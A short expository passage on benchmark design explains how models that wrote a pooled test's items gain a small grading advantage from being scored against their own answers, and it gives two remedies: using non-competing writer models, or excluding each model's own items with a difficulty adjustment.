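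Pooling also leaves the writer models with a small advantage over models that wrote none of the items. If ten models take a test that five of them wrote in equal shares, each writer is graded against its own answers, including any errors, on a fifth of the items, while the other five models have no such items. A test maker can avoid this by using only writer models that are not in the comparison. Another option is to leave out each model's own items when calculating its score, but the scores then come from different items and need an adjustment for difficulty.
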